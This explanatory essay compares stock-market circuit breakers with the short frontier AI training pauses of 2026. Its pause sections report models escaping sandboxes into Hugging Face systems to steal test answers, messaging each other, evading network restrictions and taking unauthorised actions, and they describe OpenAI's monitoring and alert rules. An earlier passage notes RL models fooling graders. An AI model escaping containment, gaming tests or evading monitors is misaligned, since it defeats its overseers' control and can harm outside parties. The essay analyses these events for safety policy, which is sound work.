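# Whether short pauses in frontier AI training behave like market circuit breakers

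## Market circuit breakers and AI training pauses

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that automatically stops trading when a price or an index moves past a set limit. American exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and exchanges in many other countries followed. In a training pause, a developer stops or delays some or all of its training of frontier models (AI models at or near the highest general capability so far) for days to a few months, intending to resume. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, stopped or delayed parts of their frontier training for days to weeks.

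The two devices have the same rationale. When events move faster than people can follow, a short stop should let people catch up. Economists have had more than thirty years to measure what trading halts do, while training pauses have a record of a few months, so it is natural to ask how much of the market evidence carries over. What a training pause should make room for is safety assessment: testing and investigation meant to show whether a model, and the way its developer trains it, is safe enough to continue. A brief pause, above all one that developers know about in advance, might give time for that. It might also only move the risk and pack it into a shorter period. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated technique for blocking harmful model outputs.)

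### The crash of 1987 and the rules since

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Over four trading days American stocks lost about $1 trillion, although only 3% of publicly traded shares changed hands. President Reagan appointed a commission to find out how so little selling could cause such large losses, and its report came out the following January (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

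The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described selling that fed on itself. A bad trade figure and a proposed tax law started the decline, which set off sales by institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices drop in order to cap losses. Mutual funds also sold, to pay customers who were withdrawing their money. Other firms expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it, which pushed prices lower and set off more sales. On 19 October 1987, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in index futures, which are contracts on the later level of a stock index. The task force concluded that stocks, futures and options were economically one market, and that much of the trouble came from their failure to act as one. It recommended price limits and trading halts that would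 work across all three together.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the first circuit breaker rules in October 1988. If the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, trading stopped on all securities markets for one hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* quotes the rules' stated purpose as "increased information flows and enhanced opportunity to assess information" when markets move violently. Under this claim, called information catch-up, a stop gives people time to learn and act on facts they could not absorb while events moved.

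The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) shows that setting the limits was harder than stating their purpose. The original lower limit of 250 points equaled a fall of about 11% at the Dow's level just before the 1987 crash. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by 27 October 1997, when a market-wide circuit breaker first went off, but the index had risen so much over the decade that a fall of only 4.5% reached it. Trading stopped for 30 minutes, then resumed, and prices kept falling to the second limit of 550 points, a total fall of 7%. The SEC then approved percentage limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too loose to trigger a market-wide halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market dropped 9% and rebounded.

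The current limits date from 2012. They are based on the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow, and the markets recalculate them daily from the previous close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors on a US government site, gives them as follows.

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
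| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

No market decline reached these limits until March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic led to four Level 1 halts in eight trading days. Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and other listed securities, along with roughly 900,000 series of options. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began and were later voided. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. In the order that made the rules permanent, the SEC agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive".

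### Halts and price limits

A trading halt is any temporary stop in trading. A price limit is weaker, because it forbids trades beyond a set price but lets trading continue within it. American rules for single stocks combine the two. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, which the exchanges designed after the flash crash, nobody may trade a stock outside a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. The band extends 5% on each side for some stocks and further for others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The limit blocks brief price swings without stopping trading, while the halt applies to longer moves that may have a real cause.

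A price limit can also operate without an automatic trading halt. In August 2026 the SEC approved price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). They were to take effect on 6 December, the same evening that major exchanges were to begin overnight trading, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). For most stocks the bands are 20% above and below recent prices, and reaching one does not stop trading. The exchange that lists a stock may still order a halt if it judges that the bands are obstructing price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with what is known about an asset. The halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

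The difference matters for AI because a developer can also either stop training altogether or continue only below some level. People use the word "pause" for both.

### What a developer can pause

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage. The model is a network with an enormous number of adjustable values. It predicts what comes next in text, computer code and other data, and the training software adjusts the values slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned language, many facts and some ability to reason. A pretraining run can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months.

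Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model tries tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a proof, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model towards behaviour that earned reward. Much of a model's skill at working alone on long tasks comes from RL, as do some of its faults, because a model can sometimes earn the reward by fooling the grader instead of doing the task.

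Developers test saved copies of a model throughout training and test more heavily before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for a tendency to deceive or disobey instructions. They often release a model in stages, giving selected customers access before the public.

"Pausing training" can mean several things with different effects. If a company stops pretraining, it delays its next generation of models but can keep improving the current one through RL. If it stops RL but continues pretraining, it builds up potential that RL has not yet developed. If it stops only releases, capability can keep growing inside the company. For example, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. That suspension stopped access to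 finished models, which is different from pausing training.

AI models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan notes that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to that model.

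Large developers have several models at different stages of training, so it is easier to pause some of the work than all of it. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its largest planned RL runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. This partial pause is closer to a price limit, which lets trading continue within a set range, than to a trading halt.

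### Announced, triggered and discretionary pauses

Pauses also differ in how they start. An announced pause starts on a date developers know beforehand. A triggered pause starts after a specified measurement or event. A discretionary pause starts when a company or government decides it should, without a rule fixed in advance.

Training pauses can be triggered, discretionary or scheduled, and markets have a counterpart for each. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers a trading halt, an exchange can decide overnight to halt a stock, and the closing bell ends trading at a time every trader knows in advance. These categories overlap slightly because a triggered pause can also come with some warning. A trader who watches the index fall by 6% has some warning of a halt, as does a developer whose models score a little higher each month on the test that would trigger a pause.

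The best-known proposal for triggered pauses in AI is *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It proposes that developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be, which a trigger has to do. Company policies try to specify this with named thresholds. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "critical" tier at which, Nolan reports, the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold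 for cybersecurity.

Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 report that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that Anthropic then answered none of those questions, and that a pause without conditions for ending it is "merely a deferral". Stock exchanges had an easier job because a 15-minute trading halt ends on schedule, whatever traders have learned, and an auction then sets the reopening price.

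### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea of a general training pause reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. They also wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

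The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover all AI research and development, or systems already on the market. Developers could have continued training systems up to the level of GPT-4. The demand for an immediate start would have left them little time to rush training beforehand, but the letter did not limit how fast they could go once the six months were over. The pause was never tested because no leading developer adopted the proposal. When the six months ended in September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories turned to asking for laws.

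Three years later, employees of frontier AI companies made a different call in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capability rises, and a pause is its extreme form. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies; Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

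The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and they have no means of slowing down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

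The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree, as the statements thezvi collected show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether one would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. The long list of names is good evidence that people in the industry want the option, but much weaker evidence of how many would support using it.

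In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to jointly pace frontier development, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already argued for pacing in terms a market regulator would recognise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that development may have to slow to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

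### The argument from trading halts

Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison with trading halts in print. Set out as an argument for short training pauses, it needs five premises:

1. Trading halts help markets by giving information time to catch up.
2. A training pause gives comparable time for safety assessment.
3. Developers do not cancel the gain by rushing before the pause.
4. Developers do not cancel the gain by surging after the pause.
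5. The activity does not simply move elsewhere while the pause lasts.

The rest of the text tests each premise. If trading halts turned out to be useless, the analogy would lose its force, but a training pause might still be worthwhile for other reasons. The other four premises concern AI directly, and anyone who defends short pauses needs them, even without the market analogy.

How comparable a training pause is to a trading halt depends largely on whether the relevant facts already exist. In a trading halt most of them do, in news reports, waiting orders and the accounts of firms under strain, and traders need time to read them. Safety researchers often have to produce their facts by experiment. Fifteen minutes may be plenty for reading the news, but nobody can write a rule that fixes in advance how long it will take to find out why a model broke out of its test environment.

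The worry that developers will rush before a pause has a direct precedent in finance, the magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a halt limit because traders fear being locked in. MIT Sloan describes a theoretical model that produces this effect. A developer who expects a pause on the first of the month has a similar reason to start its biggest training run the week before. The worry that developers will surge after a pause concerns overhang, the computing power, data and ideas that build up during the pause and developers can use all at once when it ends.

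The lesson of the 1987 crash was that a halt has to cover every market in which people can make the same trade, or trading will move to the markets still open. There were only a few such markets (stocks, futures and options), and American regulators had authority over all of them. A pause in AI training would have to cover rival companies, other countries, and the stages of training that the pausing company has left running.

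## The short training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their frontier training twice in the second half of 2026. Each time, the company alone decided what to stop and on what terms to restart. Three of the four pauses followed an accident. The shortest lasted less than two weeks, and the longest, still under way in early December, should last at least six.

### OpenAI, July and August

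The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach, which began when models in cybersecurity tests escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments, used here to keep the models off the internet). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July set off an investigation that connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

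The same tests had already stopped for a few days early in the month, after the models' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing before the people leading the response understood that the models had been reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding it, the models started doing both again.

After 19 July OpenAI stopped far more, halting inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. That alone affects a lot of RL, because every attempt at a task requires inference. The two-week pause covered RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July. The largest planned RL run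 stayed on hold longer.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. In *pacing our model development*, the company stressed that it had not paused all research, training or customer products, and its main statement of 18 August does not mention stopping pretraining.

OpenAI used the time mostly for security engineering. It isolated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, removed shared services that a model might exploit, and extended its monitoring to many previously unmonitored runs. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each stopped workload to decide whether it could safely resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing for the investigation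 alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI did not announce any test that its systems had to pass for the two-week pause to end. For the largest run, it said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not say how much would be enough.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach, and early signs that Astra might reach the "critical" cybersecurity tier. OpenAI had pledged to pause at that tier, which would make this a triggered pause, but it reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August, at least a week after the RL pause began. That conclusion therefore can't explain why the two-week pause started, though it could explain why work on Astra stayed on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold until they met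 a tougher security standard.

Outsiders learned of the slowdown in stages. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some of Astra's development, and quoted a White House official saying the company had voluntarily told the administration. OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

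Some people doubted OpenAI's explanation. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports comments from readers who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that the security work was complete. Others suspected that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. The breach certainly happened, since two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it independently. It is harder to establish whether the breach accounts for every run that OpenAI held back. According to 刘, investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time, and Altman said that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid needless pauses, but also a reason to want a respectable explanation for any delay.

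### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI also described a rule for stopping individual activities, which is the nearest thing in AI to an exchange's circuit breaker. The rule depends on a chain of monitors. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

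OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

OpenAI pauses a training run if its staff can't resolve an alert within half an hour. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. Limit Up-Limit Down works similarly, but it gives a stock's price only 15 seconds to return to its band. OpenAI's model may also have been active for some time before the alert reaches staff. Both rules are narrow, since other stocks keep trading during a halt and OpenAI's other training runs continue during a pause.

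In other ways the rule is looser than a circuit breaker. Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, while OpenAI's trigger combines the output of private software with the judgement of its staff. The rule also doesn't set how long the stop should last, and it relies on people to carry it out. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording in August left the action to the teams.

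OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller, because the requirement covers only RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the models involved in the breach) and any use of Astra with tools. Still, the extra computing is needed continuously, whether or not anything goes wrong. An exchange only has to compare an index with a number, which takes almost no computing on a quiet day.

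### Anthropic, late summer

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

According to Nolan, Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nolan gives no exact dates for the pause, but if it had lasted several weeks by the start of September, it must have begun before 19 August. Anthropic had therefore probably already stopped some training when Axios published the assurance.

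Anthropic's pause was partial. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company froze the configuration of some RL environments and paused non-essential training. Essential training presumably continued, and Anthropic decided what counted as essential.

Anthropic said it had built a system that monitors a model's actions and blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also said it had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and asked METR to review the incidents. 北京商报 counts the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work among the remedies, but Nolan dates the start of that transfer to April, months before the pause, so it should not be counted as a result of the pause.

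This is the least documented of the four pauses. Anthropic does not appear to have published a condition for resuming or the date it resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' slowdowns but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions".

### OpenAI, September

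On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got round its network restrictions during a search task and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn points out that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls in August. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, along with a second pause.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any running of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote more broadly on X that all inference for those models had stopped. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models continued, according to 北京商报. The pause was wider than OpenAI's August pause, during which smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Stopping evaluations also interrupted some of the testing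 that a pause is supposed to allow time for.

The incident was an early trial of the alert system. TechSpot reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should then have ended the run failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority alert, the run outlasted the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. Nobody can void a message that a model has sent to an outside service, the way exchanges could void the options trades that slipped through in March 2020.

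OpenAI was more specific this time about what would end the pause. It would resume only once it had "both validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI had set itself tasks rather than a measured standard, and it would judge for itself whether it had completed them. The model that escaped would not go back into training. The company planned to start a new run with more alignment work, although 北京商报 notes that the old run had already penalised this sort of escape.

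During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a complete argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It was still working on the framework.

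OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models three days later, on 1 October, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The report also dates the escape to 2 September, apparently a mistake for 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped work on the day of the escape, and at least six if it stopped only when it told the public.

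The public did not hear about the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks later, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then the company had moved frontier training into offline environments and used its strongest models to search for ways out of them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

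### Anthropic, November to January

In September Nolan quoted Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who wanted the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic's second pause fits that description. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed it on 30 November in an essay quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

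Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned values that would let a thief run the model. No incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

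The delay applies to the pretraining of one model, and the passage does not mention any stop to RL, testing or products. Amodei (2026) does not call it a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. The delay is still a training pause by the definition used here, because Anthropic intends to go ahead with the run.

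A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a public statement by Amodei, the chief executive, would make such a deception dangerous, because an employee would probably expose it. That is a reasonable point about Amodei's incentives, but outsiders still can't check the delay against the original schedule, because Anthropic had not published a starting date for the run. Traders know exactly when an exchange should be open. A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which would be harder to explain away as ordinary scheduling.

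The essay also introduced a standing rule, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* as an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait has a fixed length and a starting point that Anthropic's staff can foresee, so it resembles a scheduled market closure more than any of the four pauses does. But it restricts one use of a finished model and does not stop training.

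### Who stopped what, and who knew beforehand

In June 2026, export controls made Anthropic withdraw two finished models. Customers lost products but training could continue, which was almost the opposite of these pauses' effect.

Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek do not seem to have disclosed any comparable pause. Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab to disclose one, after OpenAI, and no other company appears to have done so since. The lack of disclosures is weak evidence that the other firms never paused, because Anthropic stopped some training for weeks before the public knew, and another developer could have done the same without ever mentioning it.

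Almost all of the disclosed pauses were discretionary. Three followed an accident, but an accident is a trigger only if a rule already requires training to stop when one happens. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could stop the run that set off an alert, but it did not require the company to halt training and evaluation across its most capable models, which OpenAI did in September. Anthropic once had a broader rule, a commitment to pause if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but Axios notes that the company rolled this back in February 2026.

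The hold on Astra comes closest to a triggered pause because of OpenAI's pledge about the "critical" tier. But OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and let Astra training and evaluations continue where they met the new security requirements.

No company announced a pause before it began. After the September escape, OpenAI warned that it might stop again as its models improved, but it gave no date that a rival or its own teams could prepare for. Anthropic's staff must have known about the November delay before the public, who heard of it only on the last day of the month in which the run should have started. The 2026 pauses therefore provide no direct evidence of whether developers rush to get training done before a pause they expect, but they provide more evidence of what companies do once they have stopped. Anthropic's current delay is the only one of the four whose earliest end was public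 while it was still going on, which should make the restart easier to observe.

| Pause | What stopped | What set it off | Length | When outsiders learned | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on its latest models for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Hugging Face breach; for the largest run, also concern about Astra | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 18 August, after the two weeks had ended | Discretionary |
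| OpenAI, from August | Many Astra workloads | Evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" cybersecurity tier | Until each workload met the new security standard | 7 August | Partly triggered |
| Anthropic, late summer | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Around 1 September | Discretionary |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluations and tool use of its most capable models | Sandbox escape on 20 September | 6 to 11 days | 25 September, during the pause | Discretionary |
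| Anthropic, November–January | Pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise its safety standard | At least six weeks | 30 November, during the pause | Discretionary |

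## What trading halts do to information and prices

Exchanges have halted single stocks many thousands of times, so economists can test in detail whether halts give traders time to catch up on information. Most of the evidence suggests that traders can find a reasonable price during a halt. Economists disagree about whether halts calm a market, partly because they use different comparisons for the halted stocks.

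### Why a halt might help

When share prices fall far below what companies seem to be worth, bargain hunters should step in and stop the fall by buying. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, explained that these buyers may stay away because they do not know at what price their orders will go through in a crash. A market order accepts whatever price is available, and that price may have changed a lot by the time the order reaches the exchange. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, but the buyer has to choose that price without knowing how many other people are buying or selling.

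This uncertainty, which Greenwald and Stein call transactional risk, matters little on an ordinary day. But when an enormous volume of sell orders arrives at once, the price at which buying and selling would balance becomes very hard to guess, and a wrong guess is expensive. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), well-informed traders in the model also don't know how many others like them are still watching the market. Many therefore wait, leaving the remaining buyers to absorb all the selling, which pushes the price down further and makes the next order even riskier.

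A trading halt gives buyers time to return. During the halt, the exchange shows how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, and anyone who thinks the shares are cheap can place a buy order. The exchange then matches the orders together at a single price.

In this account, traders learn about each other's orders during a halt and don't need to learn anything new about the companies whose shares are falling. The closest equivalent in AI would be a pause in which rival developers compared their test results and incident reports. The 2026 pauses instead mostly gave each developer time to study and repair its own systems.

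Kodres and O'Brien (1994) defended restrictions on trading as a kind of shared insurance. Many traders can't watch the market all day, so the price may move between when they decide to trade and when the trade happens. A sharp fall hurts the seller and gives the buyer a bargain, while a sharp rise does the reverse. Neither knows beforehand which way the price will move. If both dislike risk, both can gain from a rule that blocks trades at extreme prices, because each gives up some windfalls to avoid some heavy losses.

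Traders can make this bargain only before they know who will need it, which is a reason to set the rules for a halt in advance. By the same reasoning, rival AI developers might accept a pause triggered by preset rules while none of them knows whose model will trigger it, but resist a discretionary pause that would obviously hurt whoever was ahead.

Halts also prevent people from trading when they want to. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modelled a market that works perfectly, where investors trade only to share risk. In this model, a halt makes investors worse off overall because they can't adjust their holdings while the market is closed. The researchers offer the model as a benchmark, meaning that a halt has to fix a real flaw in a market, such as missing information, before its benefits can outweigh this harm.

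*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) contrasts two older views of trading halts. Fama argued in 1989 that halts only postpone volatility, which is how much a price fluctuates. Harris argued in 1998 that the effect depends on who is moving the price. A halt gives better-informed traders a chance to correct the price if uninformed traders are pushing it away from what the company is worth, but it hinders informed traders who are moving the price towards a new and accurate value.

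Hautsch and Horvath cite work by Bhattacharya and Spiegel on trading halts at the New York Stock Exchange between 1974 and 1988. Prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts that followed news, but to reverse after halts that followed an imbalance of orders.

### How an auction reopens a stock

In ordinary trading, an exchange matches a buyer with a seller whenever their prices meet, and the price can change from one trade to the next. After a halt, many exchanges gather orders into an auction instead. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority, describes the usual procedure in the EU. Some exchanges first freeze all orders for a short time. Traders can then enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. After a minimum period, this phase ends at a random moment, which makes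 it hard to time a last-second order. The exchange then finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. If that price is still outside the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction. Otherwise, it carries out the trades and returns to ordinary trading.

Suppose the waiting orders for a stock add up as follows.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
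|---|---|---|---|
| $47 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| $48 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| $49 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| $50 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

The stock reopens at $48, and 600 shares trade at that price. Even a buyer who had offered $50 pays only $48. This removes much of the risk that Greenwald and Stein described, because a buyer can bid high without fear of being the only one to pay that much.

American exchanges also use auctions to restart trading. After a 15-minute market-wide halt, Nasdaq holds a separate auction for each of its stocks. Five-minute halts in single stocks end with an auction too, according to a presentation from the Jacobs Levy Center (2023), a finance research centre at the Wharton School.

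Traders seem to make use of trading halts. Corwin and Lipson (2000), in *Order Flow and Liquidity around NYSE Trading Halts*, found that traders submitted and cancelled significantly more orders while a stock was halted. Orders sent during the halt made up a large share of those waiting at the reopening, and the reopening price predicted later prices well. This is good evidence that halts help traders catch up on new information. But there were unusually few orders close to the current price around these halts, so a fairly small trade could have moved the price.

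Hautsch and Horvath tested whether traders intended to trade on the orders they placed during five-minute halts on Nasdaq. Traders normally cancel more than 80% of limit orders. They cancelled about 70% of those placed during a halt, and only 30% to 50% before trading resumed. Most of the orders were therefore still in place when trading resumed and traders could lose money on them.

The auction that reopens trading after a halt combines the private judgements of many people, who will lose money if they are wrong, into one public price. A training pause has no equivalent, because when OpenAI or Anthropic restarts training, its own staff judge whether their repairs are good enough.

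### Why halts are hard to judge

Trading halts happen on turbulent days. In Hautsch and Horvath's sample, median stock volatility rose about tenfold around a halt. Anyone who compares such a day with a normal one will mistake the effects of the news that triggered the halt for effects of the halt itself.

Comparing a market after a halt with the minutes just before it can make the halt seem more calming than it was. An automatic halt starts when the price has just moved unusually fast, so the market might have calmed down even if trading had continued.

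Economists cannot observe how a halted stock would have traded that day without the halt. The best substitute is a similar price move after which trading continued. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared NYSE halts with "pseudohalts", periods of the same length and at the same time of day when a price had moved just as far relative to the market but trading had not stopped.

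The comparison matches halted and unhalted stocks on the size of the price move but not on the reason for it. The exchange ordered halts at its own discretion and probably chose the stocks with the most confusing news. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the news rather than the halt.

Researchers can estimate the effect of an automatic halt by comparing stocks that triggered it with stocks that nearly did. If the limit is a 10% move, a stock that fell 9% and kept trading is a good comparison for one that fell 10% and stopped, because little separates them except the halt. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, Brugler and Linton used this method on the London Stock Exchange and found that a halt after a fall made later trading in the same stock worse, while a halt after a rise had no significant effect. Brugler and Linton also concluded that halts helped to stop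 poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. The method requires a published limit, and only about half of the EU exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined disclose theirs.

Hautsch and Horvath compared Nasdaq halts with price moves from before the halt rule existed. They started with all 1,513 automatic five-minute halts between June 2010 and June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading on either side. They then found 1,755 moves of more than 5% within five minutes, between January 2009 and May 2010, in the same stocks and the same direction. That gave about nine comparisons for each halt. For volatility and each of their other measures, they calculated:

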